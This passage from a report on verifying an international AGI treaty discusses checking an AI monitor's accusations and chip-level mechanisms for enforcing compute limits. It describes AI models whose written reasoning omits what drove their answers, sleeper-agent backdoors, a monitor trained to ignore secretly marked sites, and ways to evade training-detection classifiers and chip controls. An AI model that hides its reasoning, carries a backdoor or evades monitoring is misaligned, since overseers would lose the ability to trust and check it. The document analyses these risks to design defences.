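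Neither deal ended the danger. North Korea turned to enrichment, and Syrian forces used sarin again in 2017. Inspectors could watch the reactor at Yongbyon and count the chemicals Syria handed over, but they couldn't watch sites they didn't know about. An AGI treaty would face the same problem if a violator switched off one data centre during the talks while a copy of its model kept training in another.

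## How governments would check an AI's accusation

Governments also delay when they doubt the evidence, as NATO members did over the American accusation about Russia's missile. They would have similar doubts about an AI monitor's accusation, and some new ones because nobody can be sure how the monitor reached it.

Suppose the monitor reports with 90% confidence that a state is training a forbidden model in the undeclared building with the cooling towers. The report goes to another treaty member's intelligence service, whose officers have to judge whether it is true before their government accuses anyone.

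### Looking for evidence the monitor didn't use

Rechecking the same satellite images might expose a bad interpretation, but it can't add new evidence. An invoice for AI chips, or an account from a technician who has worked in the building, would be real confirmation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates human sources such as whistleblowers, spies and interviews as highly feasible, with a lead time of under a year. That rating is for the method in general, and the officers might never find a source in this building.

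Power records could miss a real project. According to the same paper, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and the reactors on some aircraft carriers generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state could run a large cluster without using the public grid. The amount of work chips do per watt also grows about 1.6 times each year, so in three years the same compute would need about 32 megawatts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that underwater data centres, or training spread over many small clusters, would be hard to find with current methods. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) points out that nobody had seriously investigated how easily outsiders could detect underwater sites by their heat, sound or appearance.

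An unsuccessful search is therefore hard to interpret. Suppose the officers initially think the accusation is 50% likely to be true. If their search had an 80% chance of finding a real project and they find nothing, that probability falls to about 17%. If the search had only a 10% chance, it falls to about 47%, so they learn almost nothing. Few of the proposed methods have a measured detection rate, and the rate for Kimpson and colleagues' power meter comes from simulated data.

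### The mistaken accusation against Iraq

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion in March 2003, search teams found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. A presidential inquiry, the WMD Commission (2005), concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their pre-war judgements. It blamed them for collecting information poorly, making serious errors in analysis, and failing to make clear how much of the analysis rested on assumptions.

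The main assumption was that Saddam Hussein was still pursuing the weapons. According to RFE/RL (2005), the commission found that the agencies had interpreted what little evidence they had based on that assumption. An earlier inquiry by the US Senate's intelligence committee found that analysts had treated missing evidence as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding things. Under that reasoning, an empty building could not count as evidence against the accusation.

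Some of the evidence was real but ambiguous. Iraq had tried to buy thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, which the CIA thought were for centrifuges that enrich uranium. The Energy Department's centrifuge specialists thought the tubes suited artillery rockets better, and they were right. Cooling towers beside a cryptocurrency mine could similarly be mistaken for evidence of a covert AGI project.

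Other evidence came from bad sources. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories rested mainly on one defector, codenamed Curveball, whose reports reached the Americans through German intelligence. The Vindicator's *INTELLIGENCE Report* describes a reliance on sources of doubtful honesty, and reports that the commission's co-chairman, Laurence Silberman, suggested that a steady stream of exaggerated reports had misled the president. Repeated reports from one defector still come from a single source, and the same is true of repeated alerts from one AI monitor.

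In the same estimate, the agencies expressed "low confidence" in their ability to judge when Saddam would use the weapons, but treated the weapons' existence as nearly settled. Political leaders can also remove doubts that analysts have expressed. Britain's Butler review of 2004 found that the government's public dossier on Iraq had left out warnings about how limited the intelligence was. The US commission had no authority to examine how policymakers used the intelligence. The Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) objected that this left open whether White House pressure had caused part of the problem.

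The officers checking the AI's report could guard against some of these errors by writing down in advance what evidence would change their minds. For example, an invoice for mining machines might lower their estimate, and one for AI chips would raise it. They should also trace each piece of evidence to its origin, in case two apparently separate reports both came from the monitor.

### Asking for the raw data

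Next, the government would ask for the data behind the alert. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is a working example of how to share such data. The treaty bans all nuclear explosions but isn't in force, because nine states that must ratify it haven't. Its organisation, the CTBTO, already runs a worldwide monitoring network, with 307 of 337 planned facilities in operation (CTBTO, 2026).

The stations record earth tremors, underwater sound, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. CTBTO's *International Data Centre* describes how the organisation processes the tremor and sound data:

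1. Computers produce lists of possible events one, four and six hours after an event, adding data from more stations each time.
2. Human analysts in Vienna check every event on the last list and publish a corrected bulletin within two days.
3. A program then screens out events that look natural.
4. Member states receive the raw data as well as the results, and judge for themselves whether anyone has broken the treaty.

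The analysts heavily revise the computers' list of events. They delete events that never happened, separate signals that the computers wrongly combined, and look for events that the computers missed, according to CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis*. Qorbani, Wang and colleagues' *25 Years of Seismic, Hydroacoustic, and Infrasound Data Analysis at the CTBTO* reports that the computers listed 1.27 million events between June 1999 and May 2023, while the final bulletins contained 760,000. People therefore had about 145 automatic events to review each day. An AI monitor that raised a few alarms a day would give them far fewer, although an alarm about a data centre would take much longer to check than an earthquake.

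Villagrán, Mialle and Graham report that screening removes only 32% of events as natural or otherwise not nuclear. Another 35% are too small for the program to consider, 19% have too little data, and 14% remain as possible explosions. Even a clear explosion might be chemical. Radioactive traces can show that it was nuclear, but the wind may take days or weeks to carry them to a station.

The CTBTO gives every member equal access to its data but accuses nobody itself. It provides software and training to states that lack experts, and uses digital signatures to show that nobody has altered the recordings. A treaty body could do the same with an AI monitor's images and meter readings. If another government's analysts found the same pattern in the original data and could explain why a cryptocurrency mine wouldn't produce it, that would confirm the monitor's interpretation. But governments would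 probably resist sharing data centre records as freely as earthquake recordings, because those records may reveal a company's products or an army's plans.

*Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Chalmers and Wingo, 2024) cites a US National Academy of Sciences estimate that a state wanting 90% confidence of evading the test-ban network's seismic stations would have to keep an underground test below the equivalent of 100 tons of conventional explosive. A similarly useful figure for an AGI treaty would be the largest training run that a violator could be 90% sure of hiding. The proposals for AI verification describe many ways to look for such a run, but they don't yet give that figure.

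### Asking the accused state

The accused state would then have a chance to explain. The test-ban treaty would give it 48 hours to reply, while the MIRI draft would give it five days. The officers would learn almost nothing from a bare denial, because guilty and innocent states would both deny the charge. An owner who claimed to be mining cryptocurrency could offer better evidence, such as several months of payments on a public ledger that matched the building's power use. Inspectors might still want to check that the building didn't also contain AI chips.

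Asking privately first often helps. Chalmers and Wingo describe how Britain quietly questioned other members during the first six years of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Some states corrected their declarations, and others invited British officials to visit a site. In some cases nobody could be certain what had happened, because the information no longer existed.

Asking publicly has worked less well. After someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020, 45 states formally asked Russia to explain. Russia questioned whether the poison was the nerve agent Novichok, even though international inspectors had identified it, and released confidential letters and asked questions of its own. Asking privately also has a drawback, since it gives a guilty owner a chance to move the chips. The negotiators of the test-ban treaty argued for three years over whether states should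 have to seek an explanation before any inspection. Opponents feared that the evidence would fade in the meantime. The final text encourages states to ask first but lets them request an inspection at any time.

### Persuading other governments

Governments that share data can still disagree about what it means. In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. A State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, saw "very little possibility" that a tremor recorded that day was anything but an explosion, according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that watches for nuclear tests, told NPR that the signal's pattern was consistent with an explosion, but that the signal was weak and came from a single station. He thought the tremor could have been natural.

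Other checks were just as inconclusive:

- The CTBTO first announced that it had found nothing consistent with a nuclear test. Eleven days later it gave details of two very small events 12 seconds apart, both too weak for it to identify the cause. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) notes that their estimated locations were more than 100 kilometres from China's test site at Lop Nur.
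- Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared images of one part of the site from March 2020 and from three days after the alleged test. They saw no significant change, but a test could have taken place elsewhere or left no visible mark.
- Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched three days of recordings with a more sensitive method, which looks for signals resembling those of past events. It produced 30 possible events in the region, most of them probably from mining and other industry. No analyst had reviewed them.

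The more sensitive search found more candidates without settling the dispute, and a more sensitive AI monitor might do the same. The United States may have secret evidence that it considers decisive. But as Chalmers and Wingo point out, a government may be unwilling to share such evidence, and others may not understand or trust what it shares.

The accuser's motives also affect how other governments respond to an accusation. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that China called the U.S. charge a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests, which President Trump had announced the previous October. A government that accused a rival of secret AGI work just before leaving the treaty would face the same suspicion. An ally's support would therefore count as confirmation only if the ally had examined the evidence itself, preferably using its own sources.

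### Demanding an inspection

The test-ban treaty would let a state request an inspection based on the shared data, its own intelligence or both. A 51-member Executive Council would have 96 hours to decide, and at least 30 members would have to vote in favour. Under the CTBTO's treaty text, the accuser and the accused may join the debate but not vote, so a suspect couldn't block an inspection alone, as it could under the MIRI draft. A state that abused the procedure could temporarily lose its right to request inspections. Nobody has tested these rules in a real dispute. Chalmers and Wingo cite a National Academy of Sciences warning that the Council might demand so much evidence that it never ordered an inspection.

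Finding racks of undeclared AI chips in the building would confirm a violation of the MIRI draft's chip rules. To confirm the monitor's claim that the chips were training a forbidden model, inspectors would also need computer logs or saved copies of the model. An empty hall would be ambiguous, since the owner might have moved the chips. Inspectors could then check whether the building had enough power cabling and cooling for an AI cluster, and where recent deliveries had gone.

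A negative result helps only if the accuser will accept it. Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that three months of inspections had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, and the invasion began less than two weeks later. Members of an AGI treaty could agree before each inspection which findings would close the case.

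### What is different about an AI accuser

A human analyst can explain a judgement, though not always honestly or accurately. An AI can also give an explanation, but it may have little to do with how the AI reached its verdict. The MIRI draft warns that nobody can say with certainty why an AI made a particular choice. In a 2025 experiment at the AI company Anthropic, Chen and colleagues added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Results for newer models may differ.

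The monitor might therefore cite the flat power load when the country's name had decided the verdict. Governments could test for this by changing one fact at a time and running the monitor again. If it stopped flagging the site when someone replaced the country's name, the accusation would look biased. If it still flagged the site without the power data, the load hadn't been essential to the verdict, even if the monitor had cited it.

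Such a bias could arise by accident. A monitor trained mostly on American data centres might flag an unusual Chinese design as suspicious because its training data included few like it. A developer could also create a bias deliberately. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. A state that built a monitor might train it to ignore sites with some secret mark, and the swapped-name test would miss this unless the test cases included the mark.

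Someone might also give an honest monitor false evidence. Before the Iraq war, forged documents appeared to show that Iraq had arranged to buy uranium from Niger. The IAEA exposed them partly because one letter carried the signature of a foreign minister who had left office about a decade earlier, which people could check against public records. A forger with a copy of an AI monitor could keep adjusting fake invoices until the copy accepted them, so investigators would need to confirm any purchase the monitor reported with the seller and the shipping company.

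The monitor's 90% confidence may also be wrong. If a monitor is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the accusations it makes with 90% confidence are true. Further training can damage calibration. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) showed that the model's confidence matched its accuracy much better before the company trained it to be a helpful assistant. Real covert projects would be too rare to provide a track record, and calibration on mock sites may not carry over to the field, where hidden projects would be much rarer than in the test.

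### Rival monitors, tests and proofs

The MIRI draft already has the United States and China verify compliance separately, so each could build its own monitor. Suppose the undeclared building is in China and both monitors examine it.

| American monitor | Chinese monitor | What governments could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Flags the site | Flags the site | National bias is an unlikely explanation, though the same forgery could have fooled both |
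| Flags the site | Doesn't flag it | Either monitor could be biased, so analysts should compare the raw data |
| Doesn't flag it | Flags the site | The American monitor may have missed something |
| Doesn't flag it | Doesn't flag it | Mild reassurance, since both could have missed the same disguise |

Cross-checking two governments' monitors works only if neither government can edit its monitor's results. They could run both monitors in a jointly guarded building and release the results simultaneously, so that neither government could adjust its result to suit the other's. Shared training data would still weaken the cross-check. Smaller states might be unable to build a monitor at all, and would have to choose which great power's monitor to rely on.

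Published tests would give those states some evidence of a monitor's reliability, but convincing tests need many cases. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor catches at least 95% of hidden projects, testers would need 59 mock projects and no misses. To show that it wrongly flags fewer than one innocent site in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 innocent sites and no false alarms. The results would apply only to the disguises the testers had thought of, and each software update would require new tests. Violators could also learn which disguises worked if every case were published, so testers would have to keep some cases secret.

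A simpler safeguard is to make the monitor supply evidence that people can check independently, such as an address, an invoice number or the date on which the power load changed. Officers could then treat the report like an anonymous tip. If a supplier confirmed that it had delivered AI chips to the building, it would no longer matter why the monitor had flagged the site or who had built the monitor. Some projects might be visible only as a faint pattern across millions of records that no person could follow. An alert based on such a pattern could justify a closer look, but if a government asked others to punish the owner because of it, they would have to trust the monitor.

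An innocent state might also want to clear itself without revealing its secrets. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that could produce trustworthy reports of how much compute a training run used, without exposing the model or its data. Outsiders could also test a model without getting a copy of it. The paper lists protection against tampering by states as an open problem. Even a perfect report would cover only the chips that produced it, so a state could truthfully account for every chip in a declared data centre while training the forbidden model on older chips somewhere else.

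## Chips that check or enforce limits on their own use

Chip makers could build every data-centre chip to report on its own use or refuse forbidden work. Functions that do either are called hardware-enabled mechanisms. They may sit in the chip's circuits or in its firmware, the low-level code that controls the chip. The most powerful mechanisms exist only as designs, so the evidence is about engineering: what a mechanism could do, how long it would take to build, and how an owner might defeat it.

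### Why chips are a point of control

Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that an inspector in an AI data centre would find no physical trace that separates permitted computations from forbidden ones. The chips are well placed to supply the missing evidence because they handle the code and data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that every other method has to infer from the outside what the chips are doing.

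Few companies can make the chips used for advanced AI, and an advanced AI project needs many of them. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Taiwanese company TSMC made over 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023. A handful of manufacturers could therefore build a mechanism for checking or enforcing limits on use into most new AI chips.

### Checking location by signal delay

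Suppose an exporter has sold a chip to a data centre in Kuala Lumpur. A trusted computer in Singapore, about 300 kilometres away, sends the chip a random number. This computer is called a landmark server. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and sends it back. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the signed reply arrives after 6 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 1,800 kilometres, so the chip is within 900 kilometres of Singapore. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 17 milliseconds to reply.

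An owner can delay a chip's reply but can't speed it up, so a fast reply shows that the chip is near the server. A slow reply is only weak evidence that the chip has been moved, because a congested network could delay a reply from Kuala Lumpur by 20 milliseconds. Investigators would have to repeat the test from other servers or visit the site.

The method depends on the private key staying inside the chip. If a laboratory extracted the key, an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur could respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* finds it unclear whether current chips could withstand such a physical attack. It also estimates that satellite positioning such as GPS would take two to four years because chips would need antennas. GPS signals are also easy to fake and too weak to get through data-centre walls, according to Transformer's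 *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

Signal-delay checks are much closer to use. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) includes them among methods the US government could introduce in about a year. Transformer reports a successful demonstration on H100s and an estimate that worldwide coverage would take 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each. The total would be $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, or less if existing cloud servers could serve as landmarks.

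A location check reports where a chip is but doesn't restrict its use. Avellar suggests using it to decide which sites deserve a video tour or an inspection, and notes that it gives little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. For a treaty, it would work best on chips that inspectors had already registered. If a violator moved 10,000 of those chips into the undeclared building with the cooling towers, the chips would either respond from the wrong place or stop responding. A single chip might stop responding because it had broken, but if all 10,000 stopped together, inspectors would have a strong lead.

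### Attesting what a chip is running

A chip can also compute a short fingerprint of the code it has loaded and sign the fingerprint, a process called attestation. Changing even one line of the code would change the fingerprint, so an outsider can check that the chip is running an approved program.

The fingerprint doesn't show the size of a training run, which most of the treaty proposals limit. Each chip would need a meter for that, but a single chip's count wouldn't reveal a large run. A run of 10^24 FLOP spread over 10,000 H100s amounts to 10^20 FLOP per chip, which is little more than a day of ordinary use. The chips would have to exchange signed counts and establish that they were all training the same model. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) includes a design for this kind of shared count.

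*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts 20 mechanisms by feasibility. It finds that most of the nearly ready ones either monitor chips or support enforcement through paperwork. The mechanisms a treaty would need most are further from ready. These include off-switches in the hardware, proofs of what a training run did, and on-chip meters, which still need research and development.

### Limiting how many chips can work together

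Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. A manufacturer could make such training impractical by building chips that communicate at full speed only within a small group. The research organisation RAND calls this design a "fixed set". *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes requiring it for some exports, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that countries could sell such chips to states they wouldn't trust with ordinary ones.

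A fixed set enforces its limit on every owner from the day of sale, so nobody has to be accused of anything first. It can't raise a false alarm, but it also obstructs an innocent owner who needs a large cluster to forecast the weather. Someone who finds a way to train with less communication between chips could get around the limit.

The limit would also weaken as algorithms improved, just as the MIRI draft's limit of 16 unmonitored H100s would. If the manufacturer had built the set's size into the circuits, nobody could reduce it.

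### Licences that run out

Under offline licensing, a chip works normally only while it has a valid licence. The licence is a small file that identifies the chip and gives an expiry date, and the issuer signs it with a private key. The chip checks the signature and the date, and it slows down or stops when the licence lapses. It doesn't need an internet connection, because the owner can load the file by hand. The issuer could require a report on the chip's location or activity before renewing the licence.

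Licence expiry is the simplest kind of pre-authorised rule, since humans decide whether to renew and the chip only compares dates. If governments are deadlocked, a covert project using licensed chips can run only until their licences expire.

Suppose inspectors learn that licensed AI chips are in the undeclared building. The treaty body asks to see them before it renews their licences. The host government stalls, so the licences expire at the end of the month and the chips stop without anyone voting for a penalty. If it later turns out that the owner was rendering films, the issuer can send new licences, and the computers can restart from their last saved state. The owner loses some working time but no equipment. This limits the harm from a wrongful action, which was a factor in the earlier comparison of automatic action with human review. Other people could be harmed more, since a hospital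 might depend on a service running on those chips, so slowing them down may be better than stopping them.

Shorter licences limit banned runs more tightly but make the system more fragile. Ten thousand H100s need about 28 hours for a run banned by the MIRI draft, so they could finish 25 such runs on a 30-day licence, while a one-day licence would stop them about four hours before the end of the first. But if the issuer's computers failed for two days, every chip on a one-day licence would stop. With 30-day licences and evenly spread expiry dates, only about one chip in 15 would.

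*Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that licensing could let an inspecting body see how chips are used without giving it the power to refuse a licence. For example, a licence might renew automatically once the chip had sent its report. That would bring the mechanism closer to reporting, and a state worried about a rival controlling its data centres might find it easier to accept.

Manufacturers might be able to add licensing to some existing chips through a firmware update. Many chips will only start with firmware that the manufacturer has signed, so an owner can't simply delete the licence check. But according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, such a scheme is very unlikely to withstand a state's attempts to bypass it, unless something like security cameras would reveal any tampering. Cameras can protect a declared data centre, but inspectors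 can't install them in one they haven't found.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more general device, usually called flexHEG. It has a guarantee processor that checks what the AI chip is doing and a secure enclosure that protects both the processor and the chip from tampering. Like the reporting chips that O'Gara and colleagues describe, the processor can confirm facts about a training run without revealing the model. Its owners could also set it to enforce rules by blocking work that breaks them.

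In the design that Petrie and Aarne propose for strong guarantees, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor. A developer might declare a training run of 10^23 FLOP, and the processor would count the operations and stop the run if it exceeded that limit. Because the processor monitors the data directly, nobody has to trust what the AI chip reports about its work. Engineers might build this by replacing the chip's network controller, which other companies could do without the chipmaker's help.

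The rules enforced by flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) can change after the chips are sold. An update takes effect only if enough of the parties named beforehand approve it, so the United States and China might both have to sign. FlexHEGs could therefore lower their limits as algorithms improved, while the limit on a fixed set of 16 chips could not change. If the two governments stopped agreeing on updates, the old rules might become useless or the chips might stop working. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes a baseline set of rules that would serve as a fallback and a kind of bill of rights, and could let ordinary work continue during a dispute.

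Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build by 2030. But they estimate that fully built-in hardware would take one to four years to add to all the leading chip designs, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of advanced AI development. If manufacturers started in January 2027, the whole change would take 3.7 to 7.9 years and finish between late 2030 and late 2034. Adding parts to existing chips would be quicker, but an attacker might find those parts easier to disconnect.

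| Mechanism | What it does about a violation | Who decides the case | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Reports it | Humans | About a year |
| Attestation | Reports it | Humans | Chips can already attest their identity, but meters need research |
| Fixed set | Prevents large clusters | Nobody, since the limit applies to all | May take years to make secure |
| Offline licence | Slows or stops the chip at expiry | Humans, when they renew or refuse | Firmware version possible on some current chips, secure hardware needs research |
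| FlexHEG | Reports it or blocks the work | Humans, or the processor under agreed rules | 3.7–7.9 years for built-in hardware to replace older chips |

### Tampering, stolen keys and mass shutdowns

A state that wanted to cheat would own the chips and could take them apart in a laboratory for as long as it liked. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls the security problems of on-chip verification severe and unsolved. Commercial chips are a poor starting point. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, their designers hurry to beat competitors, which leaves less time for security testing, and most buyers can't judge how secure the chips are.

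For reporting, it may be enough that tampering leaves visible marks, because inspectors who open a sample of the devices would notice if a state had altered many of them. Enforcement also requires keeping the tampering from working, since a government openly breaking the treaty doesn't mind leaving marks. Petrie and Aarne would have the enclosure permanently disable the chip before an attacker got through. Unlike the rest of the system, this response can't be reversed. A faulty sensor could destroy an innocent owner's H100, worth about $30,000, and a design flaw shared by every enclosure could destroy thousands.

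The keys that sign licences and updates are another target. What an attacker can do depends on the key:

- With a licence-signing key, a thief could issue licences to every smuggled chip, but couldn't switch off anyone else's.
- If the issuer lost its only copy of that key, nobody could renew a licence, and all the chips would stop as their licences ran out.
- With the key to a remote off-switch, a thief could stop every chip at once.
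- With the key that signs firmware, a thief might do either, by removing the licence check or by disabling the chips.

Governments could require several signatures on each licence, so that stealing one key wouldn't be enough to forge one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* compares shared control of chips to distributing a veto. But if both the United States and China had to sign each licence, either could shut down the other's data centres by refusing to sign. Longer licences and staggered expiry dates would give them time to settle a dispute, but would also give a violator more time to train.

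### Chips already in use

These controls don't apply to an older chip unless someone finds it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that chips with built-in compliance rules would give technical assurance only after officials had found chip factories, and perhaps older clusters, by ordinary means. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes registering the remaining unprotected AI chips and says a treaty could probably exempt consumer graphics chips.

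The smuggled chips that the MIRI drafters believe are already in China wouldn't be on the register. Old chips fall behind new ones, so a developer in an open race soon stops using them. A covert project under a treaty has less reason to discard them, because its rivals aren't advancing and better algorithms get more out of the same hardware.

China also makes its own AI chips. Huawei shipped 572,000 of them in China in the first half of 2026, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). The United States can order Nvidia to install such a mechanism, but only China can order Huawei to. Chip-based enforcement of a treaty would therefore need China's cooperation even if the engineering worked perfectly.

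### The Chip Security Act

American politicians are already arguing over the mildest of these mechanisms. Companies legally sell AI chips to other countries, and smugglers then take some of them to China. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make this smuggling harder. The bill would require chipmakers to track their advanced AI chips and tell the government if they suspected the chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

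The bill doesn't specify a method, so site inspections, statements from companies and location signals could all qualify. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement, compared with 180 days in the May 2025 version. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that the new text mentions only "periodic" inspections, since an owner who knows the date can move the chips beforehand.

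The Act would give the government no means of disabling a diverted chip. *The Chip Security Act*, a page by the CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, quotes a clause under which the Act may not be construed as requiring a kill switch or geofencing. Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. Because the quoted wording only rules out a requirement, a manufacturer might still be free to add either function, though the group describes the clause as a ban on them.

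Bill Foster, a Democratic representative and former particle physicist who has designed chips, cosponsors the Act and wants a stricter law. In 2025 he told Reuters that he planned a bill to stop chips booting without a proper licence. In November 2026 he said he would introduce such legislation in the new year, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Advanced chips would have to verify their licences before connecting. This would move American policy from reporting to automatic enforcement, though one country would impose the rule instead of several agreeing on it.

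The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", though they put nothing in writing and Nvidia hasn't confirmed it. They were talking about tracking, so the remark isn't evidence that licensing would be as easy. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) mentions a September finding by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research centre, that location signals were the cheapest of the permitted methods.

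Opponents also worry about lost sales. The former congressman who wrote the Townhall article voted in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by developing satellites with no American parts, and he fears that buyers of AI chips would turn to Huawei in the same way. That would also weaken a treaty, because it would increase the number of chips outside the system. If China required the same mechanism in its own chips, buyers would have much less reason to switch.

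Nvidia has taken some steps towards tracking its chips. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips and can indicate which country the chips are in. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use the tool and would check customers' sites after delivery. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. A smuggler has no reason to install it, so its main use may be to show when a customer's chips disappear.

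The announcement came amid political pressure on Nvidia. US authorities were investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's chips, had smuggled some of them to China. Two days after the announcement, lawmakers questioned Nvidia's top lawyer and said afterward that nobody at the company was in charge of export compliance, according to Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had a team working to keep its technology from bad actors.

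The Act is most likely to become law as part of the annual defence bill, which almost always passes. The Senate's version already includes it, and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said he would work to keep it there, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Trump administration had not endorsed it. On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The same day, an AI security advocate told Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing was as high as 65%. Congress had not yet agreed on a final text.

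### Back doors and who can be trusted with the keys

A back door is a hidden way for an outsider to access or control a device. In 2025 Chinese authorities raised questions about the security of Nvidia's chips, and Transformer suggests the American tracking bill had added to their concerns. Nvidia answered that its chips had no back doors, kill switches or spyware, and argued that building them in would be a mistake. It worries that foreign customers who distrust its chips will buy someone else's. A kill switch is also a security risk, because anyone who stole its key could shut down the chips.

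The concern about back doors and kill switches is a weak objection to the Chip Security Act, because a location check based on signal delay requires neither. It is a much stronger objection to licensing, which exists to let an outsider stop the chip. If American officials issued the licences for China's data centres, they could damage China's economy by not renewing them.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that rival states could share both the design and the control of these chips. Open designs for security chips, such as OpenTitan, already exist, and foreign experts could examine them. Publishing a design may not be enough, because a clever weakness can be hard to spot. Some people suspect the NSA of slipping subtle flaws into two American encryption standards, one of which, DES, had been public for decades. The paper therefore suggests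 that states could design the most sensitive parts together and make each other justify every choice. Joint design matters most for the physical enclosure, because nobody can prove mathematically that an enclosure is secure.

States that couldn't work together might each supply their own guarantee processor for the same device. The device would lock down if the two processors disagreed, so an American back door that approved forbidden work would fail unless the Chinese processor had the same flaw. A third country could trust the device as long as it didn't expect the United States and China to conspire. In the paper's example, this duplication raises the extra cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price.

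Two processors protect much less well against a deliberate shutdown. China could stop American data centres by using a back door in its own processor to make that processor disagree with the American one, which would lock every device. The paper also suggests that each side build the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give both a reason to make them hard to open. It rules out the same exchange for guarantee processors, because one side could hide a flaw in the licensing mechanism and later use it to restrict the other side's chips.

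## Experiments on human judgement of machine advice and on AI in simulated crises

When a chip reports on its own use, software has to classify the readings, and an official has to decide whether to believe the result. Researchers have tested these steps separately, though never in a treaty body. They have also let AI models choose what to do in simulated crises, which gives some idea of what a machine might do if nobody reviewed its decisions.

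### How well classifiers recognise AI training

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, to detect AI training. They recorded 1,404 runs, 867 of them AI training, on nine types of chip. Their classifier missed 1.1% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the other work.

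When it labelled a run as training, it was right 97.4% of the time. But most of the test runs were training. If only one run in 1,000 were training, about 3% of those labels would be right, because of the base-rate problem described earlier.

Rahman and Tajdari then took turns playing violator and monitor. In the last round, the violator had a copy of the classifier and could pause the training whenever the copy's score rose too high. These tactics escaped detection up to 94% of the time. After the researchers retrained the classifier on some of them, it caught 43–87% of the runs that used the others. Training spread over several chips was much harder to hide, with at least 99.6% detected. This is encouraging because a large run needs thousands of chips. All these figures assume that the chip readings are genuine, but an operator who controls a chip's software can forge them.

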